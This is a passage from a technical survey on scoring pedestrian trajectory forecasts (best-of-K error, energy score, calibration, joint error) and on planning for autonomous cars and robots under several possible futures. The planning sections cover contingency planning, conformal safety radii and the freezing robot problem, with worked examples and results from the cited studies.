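Kothari and Alahi went further and removed the randomness. Their "uniform predictor" gives every pedestrian 20 paths, using the same combinations of five directions (straight on, and 25 and 50 degrees to each side) and four speeds (25%, 75%, 100% and 125% of the pedestrian's current speed). The table averages the five ETH/UCY sets, using figures that the paper rounds to 10 centimetres. SGANv2 is the paper's own forecaster.

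| Forecaster | ADE, best of 20 | ADE, best of 3 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spaced paths | 0.32 m | 0.62 m | 7.3% |
| STGAT | 0.38 m | 0.60 m | 6.1% |
| Social-STGCNN | 0.42 m | 0.60 m | 14.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer | 0.44 m | 0.94 m | 8.7% |
| SGANv2 | 0.42 m | 0.54 m | 2.8% |

The fan beats four trained networks on the best-of-20 score. For the woman at the kerb, it would put one path in 20 in the car's lane after 3 seconds, so a planner that counted paths would estimate a 5% risk when the true figure is 28%. The estimate would be the same for anyone else walking along a kerb at her speed, including someone with no reason to cross.

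Kothari and Alahi recommend scoring the best of three predicted paths and counting collisions. Both measures help, but neither clearly shows the fan's weakness. The fan's best-of-3 error is only 2 centimetres higher than those of STGAT and Social-STGCNN, and Social-STGCNN's forecasts contain twice as many collisions as the fan's.

The best current forecasters have errors of 0.20 metres or less on these recordings, lower than this fan's. A very low best-of-20 error therefore shows some knowledge of how people walk, but a moderate one may not.

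### Likelihood from samples

A score for the whole distribution should depend on how much probability the forecast gave to what happened. The negative log-likelihood does this. Smoothing samples into a density, as in the Trajectron++ tests, usually means placing a small bell curve of width $h$ around each one and averaging them (kernel density estimation):

$$\hat p(y)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\mathcal N\!\left(y;\ \hat Y^{(k)},\ h^2 I\right),\qquad \mathrm{NLL}=-\log \hat p(Y)$$

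The score depends on the kernel. Suppose all the samples are in one place and the person ends up 1 metre away. The score is 11.1 with a kernel width of 0.2 metres and 2.5 with a width of 0.5 metres, although the forecast is the same.

Weng and colleagues object that this likelihood gives no credit for plausible futures that the recording doesn't contain. That is true of a single recording but matters less over many. If we score only the choice between staying on the pavement and crossing at the kerb, with true odds of 70/30, a forecaster that gives those odds averages 0.61, while one that gives staying a 99% chance averages 1.39 (lower is better). The second forecaster scores slightly better each time someone stays and much worse each time someone crosses. The objection still applies to futures so rare that nobody in the test set chose them.

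### Distance in standard deviations

In *Social-Implicit* (2022), Mohamed, Zhu and colleagues proposed two replacements for the best-of-K error. To show why these were needed, they first moved every sample from several forecasters by 10 centimetres, which hardly changed the best-of-K errors.

Their method fits a mixture of Gaussians to the samples at each step. The average Mahalanobis distance (AMD) then measures how far the recorded position $Y$ is from the mixture's overall mean $\hat\mu$, in units of the predicted spread:

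$$\mathrm{MD}=\sqrt{(Y-\hat\mu)^{\top}\,\hat G\,(Y-\hat\mu)}$$

For a single Gaussian, $\hat G$ is the inverse of its covariance, and for a mixture it is a weighted average of the components' inverse covariances. A forecaster could lower its AMD by spreading its samples very widely, so a second measure, the average maximum eigenvalue (AMV), gives the variance in the direction of greatest spread. Lower values of both are better.

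On ETH/UCY, Trajectron++ and another forecaster, ExpertTraj, had similar best-of-20 errors of 0.19 and 0.17 metres, but their AMDs were 1.84 and 38.4. ExpertTraj's AMD was higher because its samples lay so close together that the recorded position was usually far outside them. The similarity in distance error is doubtful, because the 0.19 matches the figure originally published for Trajectron++, which Weng and colleagues trace to a bug that let the model use data it should not have had. They measured 0.32 metres after fixing it.

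AMD also works badly for forecasts with several peaks, which are the ones that matter here. Suppose a forecaster gives the woman at the kerb the true distribution, with two peaks and a scatter of 0.5 metres around each. The overall mean lies between the peaks, where she will not be, and $\hat G$ uses the narrow scatter of each peak, so the expected AMD is about 5.1. A single Gaussian stretched across the gap has the same AMV and an AMD of about 1.3, so it scores better than the correct forecast on the two measures together. Mohamed and colleagues also rank forecasters by the average of AMD and AMV, which adds a distance in standard deviations to a variance in square metres.

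### The energy score

Averaging the errors of all the samples would use every path, but that average is lowest when they all follow the likelier future. The energy score corrects this with a second term that rewards spread. For a forecast distribution with independent samples $X$ and $X'$, it is

$$\mathrm{ES}=\mathbb E\lVert X-Y\rVert-\tfrac12\,\mathbb E\lVert X-X'\rVert$$

A program can estimate it from $K$ samples without fitting a density:

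$$\widehat{\mathrm{ES}}=\frac1K\sum_{k}\lVert \hat Y^{(k)}-Y\rVert-\frac{1}{2K(K-1)}\sum_{j\neq k}\lVert \hat Y^{(j)}-\hat Y^{(k)}\rVert$$

The energy score is strictly proper. Zhou and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average for any sample of two or more. Dividing by $K^2$ instead of $K(K-1)$ is an easy mistake that favours narrow forecasts. With the two kerb futures and 20 samples, this mistake would add 6 centimetres to the score.

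If a forecaster puts a share $a$ of its samples on the pavement and the true probability that the pedestrian stays there is $p$, the expected energy score at the kerb is $5.9\left[(a-p)^2+p(1-p)\right]$ metres. This is lowest when $a=p$. The table compares three forecasts, treating the futures as exact points. The last column gives the score for only the choice between staying and crossing.

| Samples on the pavement | FDE, best of 20 | Energy score | Negative log-likelihood |
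|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.8 m | 1.8 m | infinite |
| 70% (true odds) | 1.4 mm | 1.2 m | 0.61 |
| 51% | 0.005 mm | 1.5 m | 0.69 |

The best-of-20 error is lowest for the 51% forecast, while the other two scores are lowest for the true odds.

The energy score barely changes, though, when a forecaster ignores rare events. If the true chance of a crossing is 1% and the forecaster never predicts one, the expected score rises by only 0.6 millimetres. The log-likelihood, by contrast, becomes infinite the first time somebody crosses.

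It is also rather insensitive to how positions at different moments fit together, so it may barely penalise the jumps between futures that separate mixtures at each step can cause. Scoring each moment on its own would miss them completely. Zhou and colleagues therefore add the variogram score, which compares the differences between pairs of moments $s$ and $t$. For one coordinate, with weights $w_{st}$, it is

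$$\mathrm{VS}=\sum_{s,t}w_{st}\left(|Y^s-Y^t|^{1/2}-\mathbb E\,|X^s-X^t|^{1/2}\right)^2$$

The variogram score is not strictly proper, so it can supplement the energy score but not replace it.

In tests on repeated drives by 11 people, the simulator predicted unseen drives better when fitted with the energy score than with the other scores that need only samples. The predicted range was still too narrow because the simulator could not reproduce some lasting disturbances, a fault that a good score can reveal but can't fix.

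### Lists with probabilities

Driving benchmarks usually score a short list of paths, each with a probability. *LANet* (2025) describes the measures for Argoverse 2, a large set of driving recordings. One is the miss rate, the share of cases in which no predicted path ends within 2 metres of the recorded end point. A few huge errors can't dominate this score, but a miss of 2.1 metres counts the same as one of 20. Two metres is also a generous margin for a pedestrian, since someone that far from the predicted point can be in a car's lane instead of on the kerb.

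A second measure, brier-minFDE, adds a penalty based on the probability $\pi$ that the forecaster gave to the closest path:

$$\text{brier-minFDE}=\mathrm{minFDE}_K+(1-\pi)^2$$

If the model gave the closest path a probability of 30%, the penalty is $(1-0.3)^2=0.49$. With two possible futures, the expected penalty is lowest when the model gives each future its true probability. For the woman at the kerb, if the model gives probability $a$ to the future that has a 70% chance, the expected penalty is $0.7(1-a)^2+0.3a^2$, which is lowest at $a=70\%$.

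A penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability given to the future that happened, can favour inaccurate probabilities when there are three or more futures. Suppose the forecaster has one exact path for each of three futures with true probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. The expected penalty is lowest if it reports 61%, 35% and 3% (rounded). With true probabilities of 70%, 25% and 5%, the best report gives the third future no probability at all. That makes the penalty a poor choice for a car that should brake at a 0.1% risk. The full Brier score, a standard measure for probability forecasts, avoids this problem by also penalising the probabilities given to futures that didn't happen.

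### Calibration

Calibration is easiest to see in a plot of forecast probability against observed frequency. For example, one point shows the fraction of people who crossed among those given about a 30% chance of crossing. If the forecasts are calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal.

For forecasts of position, *AeroCast* (2026), a paper on predicting the paths of flying obstacles, compares the size of the predicted spread with what happened. For a Gaussian, the share of outcomes within $z$ standard deviations of the mean should be

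$$2\Phi(z)-1$$

which is 68% for $z=1$. If only 40% of the recorded positions fall within one predicted standard deviation, the forecaster is overconfident. The paper repeats the comparison for values of $z$ from 0.1 to 3. This test suits forecasts with one peak. With two peaks, the mean may be a place where nobody goes, so a better test uses the smallest regions that hold a given share of the forecast probability.

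Calibration alone is not enough. If 30% of people crossed, a forecaster that gave everyone a 30% chance of crossing would be perfectly calibrated, but a planner couldn't use it to distinguish the people who would cross from those who wouldn't.

The available data is also too small to test the low probabilities that matter most for a self-driving car. With 1,000 people in the 30% group, the measured share has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points. If a forecaster gave each of the 1,536 pedestrians in ETH/UCY a 0.1% chance of some event, the expected count would be about 1.5. Estimating a 0.1% rate with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 100,000 cases.

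### Several people at once

The usual score, like the marginal training loss, uses the best path for each person separately. Weng and colleagues rescored existing forecasters on ETH/UCY using the rule from their joint loss, which uses the same one of the 20 samples for everyone.

| Forecaster | ADE, each person separately | ADE, one sample for everybody |
|---|---|---|
| Social GAN | 0.53 m | 0.59 m |
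| Trajectron++ | 0.32 m | 0.45 m |
| MemoNet | 0.22 m | 0.43 m |
| AgentFormer | 0.23 m | 0.38 m |
| AgentFormer with joint loss | 0.25 m | 0.36 m |

MemoNet has the lowest error in the first column but not in the second. In Weng and colleagues' averages, joint errors range from 1.1 times the separate errors for Social GAN to 2.0 times for MemoNet, although they describe joint errors as about twice the separate ones.

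Crowd size also affects the joint error. MemoNet's error rose from 0.41 to 0.50 metres on ETH, with 1.4 people per sequence, and from 0.24 to 0.69 on UNIV, with nearly 26. Even a perfect forecaster would show some of this increase, because 20 samples can't cover every combination of what 26 people might do. Joint errors are therefore useful for comparing forecasters on the same recordings, but not for comparing crowded scenes with quiet ones.

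Weng and colleagues used a 20-centimetre threshold for collisions and found that 0.5% of the people in the recordings collided. In the forecasts, 5% to 11% did, even by the lower of the paper's two counts. A forecasting model can keep its collision rate low by predicting that people stop, and one version of SGANv2 did this in simulated crowds. Kothari and Alahi detected it by measuring the distance from the end of each predicted path to the person's eventual destination, which is possible only when the destination is known.

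### More than one true future

All these scores compare a forecast with one recorded future per person. The Forking Paths recordings, described earlier, have several for each simulated walker. With $J$ true continuations, Liang and colleagues find the closest forecast to each one and average the errors:

$$\frac1J\sum_{j=1}^{J}\ \min_{k}\ \frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\lVert \hat Y^{t,(k)}-Y^{t,(j)}\rVert$$

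A forecaster now has to cover all the continuations of the same past to get a low error, but it can still add useless paths without penalty. The researchers trained several forecasters on real video and tested them on the simulated scenes. They repeated each single-path forecaster's output 20 times. The table gives errors for the view from above. Multiverse, the paper's own forecaster, predicts a probability for each cell of a grid.

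| Forecaster | Different paths | Average error, best of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 1 | 198 px |
| LSTM | 1 | 184 px |
| Social LSTM | 1 | 180 px |
| Social GAN | 20 | 173 px |
| Next | 1 | 167 px |
| Multiverse | 20 | 158 px |

A single path from Next was closer to the various futures, on average, than the best of 20 paths from Social GAN. Next also had camera images and other scene information, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of predicting one path instead of many. But it shows that a varied set of paths may still miss the futures that people choose.

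Multiverse had a much larger lead on negative log-likelihood. At the shortest of three horizons it scored 2.2, against 8.3 for Next and about 10 for Social GAN. However, the test favours Multiverse, which outputs grid probabilities directly, while the researchers had to convert the other forecasters' paths to the same grid.

Several features of the simulation limit what the results can show:

- The other walkers and cars follow their recorded paths and don't react to the person being steered, so the data contains only one side of any negotiation over who goes first.
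- The annotators knew where they had to go, and the researchers discarded attempts that collided or ran out of time. Hesitation, mistakes and changes of mind are therefore probably rarer than in a real street.
- The researchers chose scenes where several destinations were plausible, added extra pedestrians, and left out two cluttered places that they couldn't rebuild, including UNIV, the most crowded ETH/UCY set.
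- Without realistic odds for each route, the data can test coverage but not calibration.

Liang and colleagues checked how realistic their simulation was by training forecasters on simulated versions of real recordings and testing them on real ones. Multiverse's error rose from 18.5 to 22.9 pixels and Next's from 19.8 to 27.4, which dropped Next from second place to third. Some of the increase came from having less training data, since the simulated set held about 60% of the real trajectories.

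### What papers report in 2026

The best-of-20 error is still the main score for pedestrians, but it now barely separates the leading forecasters. In the ETH/UCY comparison by Lee and colleagues, three forecasters have an ADE of 0.20 metres and five more have 0.21. Mohamed and colleagues had warned in 2022 that a difference of 1 centimetre could come from an annotation error or a lucky sample.

Lee and colleagues also report the collision and spacing figures given earlier. They concede their method improves single-path forecasts only slightly and doesn't guarantee safe predictions. *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026), which includes tests on ETH/UCY, uses the energy score alongside the best-of-K error. *AeroCast* reports a score from the same family, along with calibration and results for the best of five samples. The better measures are therefore in use, but they are not yet the standard for comparing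 pedestrian forecasts.

### Which scores to use

No single score covers everything a planner needs. The following set would catch the main faults.

| Test | What it would catch |
|---|---|
| Constant velocity and an evenly spaced fan, under the same rules | Accuracy that comes from easy recordings or from scatter |
| Error of the likeliest path, and best-of-K error for $K$ of 5 and 20 | A poor main forecast, or common futures that are missing |
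| Energy score on whole paths, with the variogram score | Wrong odds, too much or too little spread, and paths that jump between futures |
| Log-likelihood and a calibration plot for one event, such as entering the car's lane within 4 seconds | Rare dangers that the forecaster gives too little probability |
| Joint error, and the collision rate beside the recorded one | Futures that don't fit together |
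| Separate results for each place and for close encounters | Scene bias, and failures that an average hides |
| Coverage and precision on Forking Paths | Missing alternatives and implausible extra paths |

Pedestrian forecasting papers should prioritize the energy score, because it needs only the 20 samples they already generate. For a car, the log-likelihood of a pedestrian entering its lane is more important, because the predicted probability of that event determines when the car brakes. Estimating that probability requires far more than 20 samples, or a separate probability output. Scoring it would also require far more recorded crossings than ETH/UCY contains, and even a good score would not replace a closed-loop test of the forecaster and planner together.

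## Planning with several futures without freezing

A planner with good probabilities still needs a rule for choosing one movement. Suppose the woman at the kerb will reach the usual crossing place in 1 second, with the same 30% chance of crossing. The car is 48 metres from that place and travelling at 50 km/h. The road is wet, so the car can brake at only 4 m/s². It again needs 0.9 seconds to recognise a turn and apply the brakes.

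If the car keeps its speed for the next second, it will be 34.1 metres away when she turns and will need 36.6 metres to stop, so it will hit her at about 16 km/h. If it eases off at 1 m/s² instead, it will be 34.6 metres away, doing 46 km/h, and will need only 32.4 metres to stop. If it brakes now, it will stop short of the crossing place whatever she does. As before, braking to a stop costs 1 and a collision costs 1,000. Easing off costs 0.1.

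| Next second | Cost if she stays | Cost if she crosses | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep 50 km/h | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| Ease off, then stop only if she turns | 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Brake to a stop | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Slowing early has the lowest expected cost because it lets the car stop later without committing it to a stop. This holds only if the car can change its plan. If it eased off and then held 46 km/h whatever she did, it would reach the crossing place 2.7 seconds after the turn, when she would be in its lane. As a fixed plan, easing off has an expected cost of 300.1, the highest of the three.

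### Choosing one fixed plan

The first rule, which gave the braking threshold earlier, is to minimise expected cost. With $\pi_k$ for the probability of future $k$ and $C(a,k)$ for the cost of plan $a$ in that future, the planner solves

$$\min_a\ \sum_k \pi_k\,C(a,k)$$

Among fixed plans, the car should brake.

Another rule sets a cap $\delta$ on the probability of a collision, which researchers call a chance constraint. The planner then minimises only the ordinary costs $c(a)$, such as delay and discomfort:

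$$\min_a\ c(a)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad P(\text{collision}\mid a)\le\delta$$

With a cap of 1%, the car brakes when the chance of crossing is 30% but drives on when it is 0.5%, even though driving on then has an expected cost of 5. The cap is also the same for a light bump and a fatal impact. In *RACP*, Mustafa, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2024) therefore multiply the probability by a severity that depends on the masses and speeds of both parties. They acknowledge that their formula leaves out how easily a pedestrian is injured.

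Their cap limits the risk at each moment separately, so the risk over the whole plan can be much higher. A plan with a 0.9% risk at each of ten moments passes a 1% cap, but if the risks are independent, its total risk is 8.6%.

Planning for the worst case uses no probabilities:

$$\min_a\ \max_k\ C(a,k)$$

The car brakes, and would brake even if only one person in a million crossed. At the other extreme, a planner that considers only the most likely future keeps driving until the chance of crossing passes 50%. The table compares these rules with a plan that can branch after the first second.

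| Rule | 30% chance | 0.5% chance | 0.05% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likeliest future only | Drive on | Drive on | Drive on |
| Least expected cost, fixed plan | Brake | Brake | Drive on |
| Collision probability at most 1%, fixed plan | Brake | Drive on | Drive on |
| Worst case, fixed plan | Brake | Brake | Brake |
| Least expected cost, branching plan | Ease off | Ease off | Ease off |

### Sharing the first move

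A contingency plan contains one path for each future, and all the paths start with the same movements because the car can't yet tell which future it is in. Phiquepal and Toussaint (2026), in *Optimizing Trajectory-Trees in Belief Space*, write the problem as

$$\min_{\tilde u,\,u_m,\,x_m}\ \sum_m p(m)\sum_t c_m\big(x_m(t),u_m(t)\big)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad g_m\big(x_m(t),u_m(t)\big)\le 0\ \text{ for all } m,t,\qquad u_m(t)=\tilde u(t)\ \text{ for } t<L$$

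Here $p(m)$ is the probability of future $m$, and $x_m$ and $u_m$ are the car's states and controls in that branch. The states must follow the car's laws of motion. The constraint $g_m$ enforces safety requirements, such as stopping for a person who crosses. The last condition makes every branch use the same controls $\tilde u$ for the first $L$ steps.

Probabilities affect only the costs. The safety constraint applies to every listed future, however unlikely, so the shared first move must leave a safe way to continue in each one. In the kerb example, the car can't keep driving at 50 km/h if the list includes a future in which the pedestrian crosses. The constraint doesn't protect against a crossing that the forecaster leaves off the list.

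Without that hard constraint, easing off has an expected loss of $0.1+p$ for a crossing probability $p$, compared with $1000p$ for driving on and 1 for braking. Easing off is therefore best whenever $p$ lies between 0.01% and 90%. The best action is the same throughout this range, which is useful because forecasters' probabilities are often unreliable.

A planner can also give the worst outcomes extra weight without planning only for the worst case. *Interactive multi-modal motion planning with Branch Model Predictive Control* (Chen, Rosolia and colleagues, 2021) does this with the conditional value at risk, which is the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. Easing off has an average cost of 0.7 over the worst half of outcomes, so the car still eases off. Over the worst 30%, its average cost is 1.1, so the car brakes.

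### When to commit

The car chooses a branch once the woman's movement reveals her choice. Mustafa and colleagues update the probability $b(\lambda)$ of each intention $\lambda$ by Bayes' rule. With $f_\lambda$ for the density that the forecast for that intention gives to the person's latest observed state $y$, the rule is

$$b^{+}(\lambda)=\frac{f_\lambda(y)\,b^{-}(\lambda)}{\sum_{\lambda'}f_{\lambda'}(y)\,b^{-}(\lambda')}$$

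Suppose the woman turns sharply into the road without slowing, and the car measures her position with a standard deviation of 15 centimetres in each direction. If each measurement falls where she would be if she were crossing, the car can use the latest one alone to raise its probability of a crossing from 30% to about 51% after 0.1 seconds and 93% after 0.2 seconds. By 0.4 seconds, a crossing is practically certain. The car would take longer to classify somebody who first slows down or drifts towards the kerb.

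The planner has to assume a time by which it will have identified the correct future. Mustafa and colleagues warn that a wrong estimate of this time can put the car on the wrong branch and cause a collision. In the kerb example, easing off at 1 m/s² leaves the car 2.2 metres to spare, which it covers in 0.17 seconds. If recognising the turn takes 0.6 seconds instead of 0.4, the car can't stop in time. Easing off at 2 m/s² would increase the margin to 0.57 seconds.

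If the planner assumes too late a branching time, the car may miss useful manoeuvres because its shared first move has to suit every future for longer, as Bouzidi, Derajic and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC*. Their planner calculates the latest time at which the car can still follow any of its branches.

Some planners keep a separate emergency path instead of a full plan for each future. *CogDrive* (2025) plans a short path that is meant to be safe in every predicted future. Mustafa and colleagues describe an older version, where the car follows a plan based on the most likely futures but checks at every step that it still has an emergency manoeuvre for the others. They caution that this manoeuvre may keep the car safe only for a limited time, and that the car may not find another one afterwards.

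### Does branching help?

Phiquepal and Toussaint tested their method in a simulated street where pedestrians on the pavement might cross. The car made a new 5-second plan ten times a second, and each plan assumed that everyone's intention would be clear after 1 second. The worst-case planner prepared to stop for every pedestrian whose intention was uncertain. An idealised planner had advance information about who would cross. Each test covered 30 minutes of driving, and the penalty score combined hard acceleration or braking with departures from the desired speed.

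| Pedestrians per km, share who cross | Worst case | Branching | Full information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 5% | 7.8 m/s, cost 66 | 10.7 m/s, cost 31 | 12.6 m/s, cost 16 |
| 80, 1% | 5.0 m/s, cost 94 | 8.6 m/s, cost 47 | 12.4 m/s, cost 19 |
| 80, 25% | 2.9 m/s, cost 128 | 3.9 m/s, cost 116 | 4.2 m/s, cost 115 |

Branching halved the cost in the first two rows. In the last row, with up to four pedestrians within planning range, somebody was likely to cross, so even full information reduced the cost only a little. The gain from branching was similar on a slalom course where most of the detected obstacles did not exist, closing 65% to 74% of the gap in cost between the worst-case planner and full information.

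These results show that branching is better than assuming the worst, but the experiment did not compare it with a fixed plan chosen by expected cost or with a cap on risk. The simulation also supplied the crossing probabilities directly and eventually revealed every pedestrian's intention, and a real forecaster does neither.

Four pedestrians with two options each have 16 joint futures, but Phiquepal and Toussaint needed only five branches, because a car on a straight street has to stop for the nearest person who crosses, whatever the people further along do. With $p_i$ for the crossing probability of the $i$th person ahead, the probability that person $m$ is the nearest to cross is

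$$p(m)=p_m\prod_{i<m}(1-p_i)$$

If three pedestrians each have a 15% chance of blocking the road, it is free 61% of the time. Planning took about 20 milliseconds with five branches and 4 milliseconds with the worst-case planner. *Control-Tree Optimization* (Phiquepal and Toussaint, 2023) had earlier tested up to 100 branches and found that computing time grew in proportion to the number of branches.

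At a junction, people could take several different paths. Ignoring the least likely futures would save planning time but could leave out the dangerous ones. Bouzidi and colleagues instead work out which stretch of road the car could safely occupy at each moment in each predicted future. If these stretches overlap enough for two futures, the planner merges them into one branch and keeps only the overlap, which is safe in both. The resulting plan may be more cautious, but it still accounts for every predicted future.

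### A safety radius from past errors

Most of these rules rely on the forecaster's own probabilities. Conformal prediction instead sets a safety margin from the forecaster's past errors, without assuming that the forecast probabilities are right or that the errors follow a bell curve.

Suppose a forecaster has predicted where people would be in 3 seconds in 99 separate encounters. Sort the 99 errors by size and take the 95th smallest as a radius, $r$. If the next encounter is exchangeable with the others, meaning that any ordering of the 100 is equally likely, the new error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It has a 95% chance of being among the 95 smallest, so

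$$P(\text{new error}\le r)\ \ge\ \frac{95}{100}$$

The planner draws a circle of radius $r$ around the forecast position and keeps the car out of it. The radius is the $k$th smallest of $n$ past forecast errors, where $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$ and $\alpha$ is the permitted failure rate.

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 encounters that researchers might have collected. For any one set, the true coverage varies around that figure with a standard deviation of about 2 percentage points. A much stricter guarantee requires more than 99 errors. A failure rate of 0.1%, the braking threshold, requires at least 999 past encounters, and with 999 the radius is the largest error among them.

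### Many moments and many people

One radius covers one person at one moment, so a forecast for ten people over 12 time steps needs 120 radii. If each fails 5% of the time, six will fail on average. For a 95% chance that none fails, the simplest method divides the 5% equally among the 120, so each may fail only 0.042% of the time. Each radius then needs at least 2,399 past errors instead of 99. If errors scatter around the forecast with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres in each direction, the radius grows from 1.2 to 2.0 metres.

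A more efficient method records a single number for each past scene, the largest error over all its people and time steps. With 99 past scenes, the 95th smallest of these numbers gives a radius that covers everybody in a new scene at every time step with at least 95% probability. Errors grow with time, so dividing each error by the typical error at its time step first keeps the last step from making the radii for earlier steps unnecessarily large. The new scene must also be exchangeable with the old ones, so radii from quiet streets do not carry over to a crowded station.

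### One circle around two futures

A single circle works badly when a pedestrian could take either of two paths. If the forecaster predicts that the woman will stay on the pavement, but 30% of people cross, a circle that captures 95% of outcomes must include most of the crossings. Its radius is then about 6.4 metres, which blocks the car's lane. The circle covers 130 square metres, although she will almost certainly be in one of two small areas.

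A better score is the distance from the recorded position to the nearest forecast position. With one forecast on the pavement and one on the road, the radius falls to 1.2 metres, and the two circles together cover 9 square metres. The forecaster still has to include a crossing among its paths, and the circles don't show which future is more likely.

When crossings are rare, the circle can fail in a more dangerous way. At a kerb where 3% of people cross, a circle of radius 1.4 metres around the pavement forecast contains 95% of outcomes but none of the crossings. The guarantee holds, but the car gets no warning of an event 30 times as likely as its braking threshold. Calculating a separate radius for people who cross would help, but the car would need to know in advance who will cross.

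### When the robot changes the errors

The 95% also depends on people behaving as they did when researchers collected the errors, and a robot's own movement can change how people behave. Suppose the past errors come from a cautious robot that stayed well away from people. A robot that plans with the new radius drives closer, so people dodge more and their paths become harder to forecast. If the scatter of the errors grows by half, the 1.2-metre circle contains only 74% of outcomes.

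Recalculating the radius with the new errors changes the robot's behaviour again. Researchers could repeat this until the radius stops changing, but it may never do so. Successive forecasts of the same person also tend to be wrong in the same way, so 99 errors from one encounter are not 99 independent samples.

An adaptive version adjusts the permitted failure rate after each forecast. With $m_t=1$ if the person left the circle and 0 if not, and a small step size $\gamma$,

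$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(0.05-m_t)$$

A miss lowers $\alpha$, which enlarges the next circle, while a hit makes the next circle slightly smaller. Over a long run, the share of misses approaches 5% even if people's behaviour changes. But the circle grows only after somebody has stepped outside it, and the misses could all happen in the crowded moments when they matter most.

### Why robots freeze

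Trautman and Krause (2010) named the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. When a crowd is complex enough, the planner rates every path forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

Growing uncertainty is one cause of freezing. Suppose a robot forecasts each person's velocity with a standard deviation of 0.3 metres per second in each direction. After 5 seconds, the standard deviation of the position is 1.5 metres, and a circle with a 95% chance of containing the person covers 42 square metres. In a small room, a circle that size can block every route.

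Many researchers therefore tried to make individual forecasts more precise. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, argues that even perfect individual forecasts would not cure the problem. If the robot knows the paths $z_1,\dots,z_n$ exactly and treats them as fixed, it has to find its own path $f_R$ that minimises

$$J(f_R)=c(f_R,\,z_1,\dots,z_n)$$

where $c$ combines the length of the robot's path with penalties for collisions. Another person can block a route but never open one, so the lowest possible cost can only stay the same or rise as the crowd grows. Uncertainty about the paths makes more of the space look occupied, which raises the cost further.

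If four people, each half a metre wide, walk abreast and evenly spaced along a corridor 4 metres wide, they leave five gaps of 40 centimetres. A robot half a metre wide fits through none of them, however accurate its forecasts. But if the two people in the middle each move 15 centimetres aside, the gap between them grows to 70 centimetres and the robot can pass.

Trautman concludes that the minimum cost grows without limit. That is too strong if the robot can wait until the crowd has gone, since waiting has a finite cost, but a robot that waits is still frozen. The argument also treats a forecast as "perfect" if it gives the fixed paths the four people would take if the robot were not there. A truly perfect forecast would include their moving aside, but it would then depend on what the robot did, so the robot could not calculate it before choosing its own path.

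### Interacting Gaussian processes

To include people's reactions, Trautman treats the robot as one more member of the crowd and forecasts everybody together, with no one having priority. A forecaster could instead predict the crowd for each path the robot might take, assuming that people will make way. Trautman rejects this because it treats the robot as able to control the crowd, which would make it aggressive and potentially dangerous.

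The method starts with a Gaussian process for each person, which is a probability distribution over smooth paths. A likely destination enters as if it were a measurement of the path's end point. The robot has a Gaussian process too, which leads to its own destination. Multiplying the separate distributions by an interaction term $\psi$ gives the joint forecast:

$$p(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n\mid z)=\frac1Z\,\psi(f_R,f_1,\dots,f_n)\prod_{i}p(f_i\mid z_i)$$

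$$\psi=\prod_{i<j}\prod_{\tau}\left(1-\alpha\,e^{-d_{ij}(\tau)^2/2h^2}\right)$$

Here $f_i$ is a future path, $z_i$ are the past observations of person $i$, $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1, and the products include the robot. The distance between $i$ and $j$ at moment $\tau$ is $d_{ij}(\tau)$. The constants $\alpha$ and $h$ set the strength and reach of the avoidance. (Trautman prints the distance both with and without the square.)

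Suppose the robot replaces one of the two people in the corridor example, where separate forecasts give a 50% chance of a collision. With $\alpha=0.99$ and $h=0.5$ metres, and counting only the moment when they meet, the factor is 0.01 if the robot and the other person are in the same place and 0.87 if they pass 1 metre apart. After rescaling, the chance of a collision is about 1%.

To steer the robot, the program finds the most probable set of paths for the robot and everyone around it. The robot takes the first step of its path, and the program repeats the calculation with new observations. The program approximates the joint distribution by drawing paths from the separate forecasts and weighting each set by $\psi$. This is similar to the joint sampling described earlier, but it includes the robot.

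A more elaborate version allows several destinations per person. In *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, by Trautman, Ma and colleagues, the destinations are places in a cafeteria where people lingered, such as food stations. The program samples sequences of destinations and walking times, and gives more weight to those that fit the person's movement so far.

### The cafeteria trial

Trautman and colleagues tested the method at lunchtime in a cafeteria at the California Institute of Technology. A wheeled robot, dressed in a sun hat so that people would notice it, had to travel 6 metres through a crowd of five to thirty people. Overhead cameras tracked everybody, but the planner received data on only the five people most likely to collide with the robot. Over about three months, the researchers attempted around 800 runs and completed 488.

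An operator stayed within a few metres of the robot and stopped it if it came within 1 metre of somebody and neither was making progress towards avoiding a collision. Those runs counted as unsafe. The non-cooperative planner, which used the multiple-destination forecasts but no interaction term, was unsafe in 63% of runs, compared with 28% for the basic interacting version and 19% for the multiple-goal version.

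However, some planners faced denser crowds than others. The table lists the unsafe runs at each level of crowding, with the figures for the least crowded level calculated from the totals.

| Crowding | Non-cooperative | Basic interacting | Multiple-goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (emptiest) | 0 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 0 of 16 |
| 2 | 5 of 19 | 2 of 12 | 2 of 30 |
| 3 | 12 of 22 | 1 of 11 | 6 of 28 |
| 4 | 12 of 16 | 4 of 10 | 2 of 13 |
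| 5 | 17 of 21 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 7 |
| 6 | 19 of 21 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 9 |
| 7 | 7 of 8 | 6 of 7 | 3 of 3 |
| 8 (fullest) | 8 of 8 | 5 of 7 | 2 of 2 |

More than two-thirds of the multiple-goal runs took place in the three least crowded bands, compared with 41% of the non-cooperative runs. If the multiple-goal planner had faced the non-cooperative planner's mix of crowds and failed as often in each band as it actually did, it would have been unsafe in about 32% of runs. If both planners had faced the multiple-goal planner's mix, the non-cooperative planner would have been unsafe in 48% of runs and the multiple-goal planner in 19%. After adjusting for crowding, the cooperative model reduced unsafe runs by a factor of 2 to 2.5, which is still a large effect. Every planner usually failed in the two most crowded bands.

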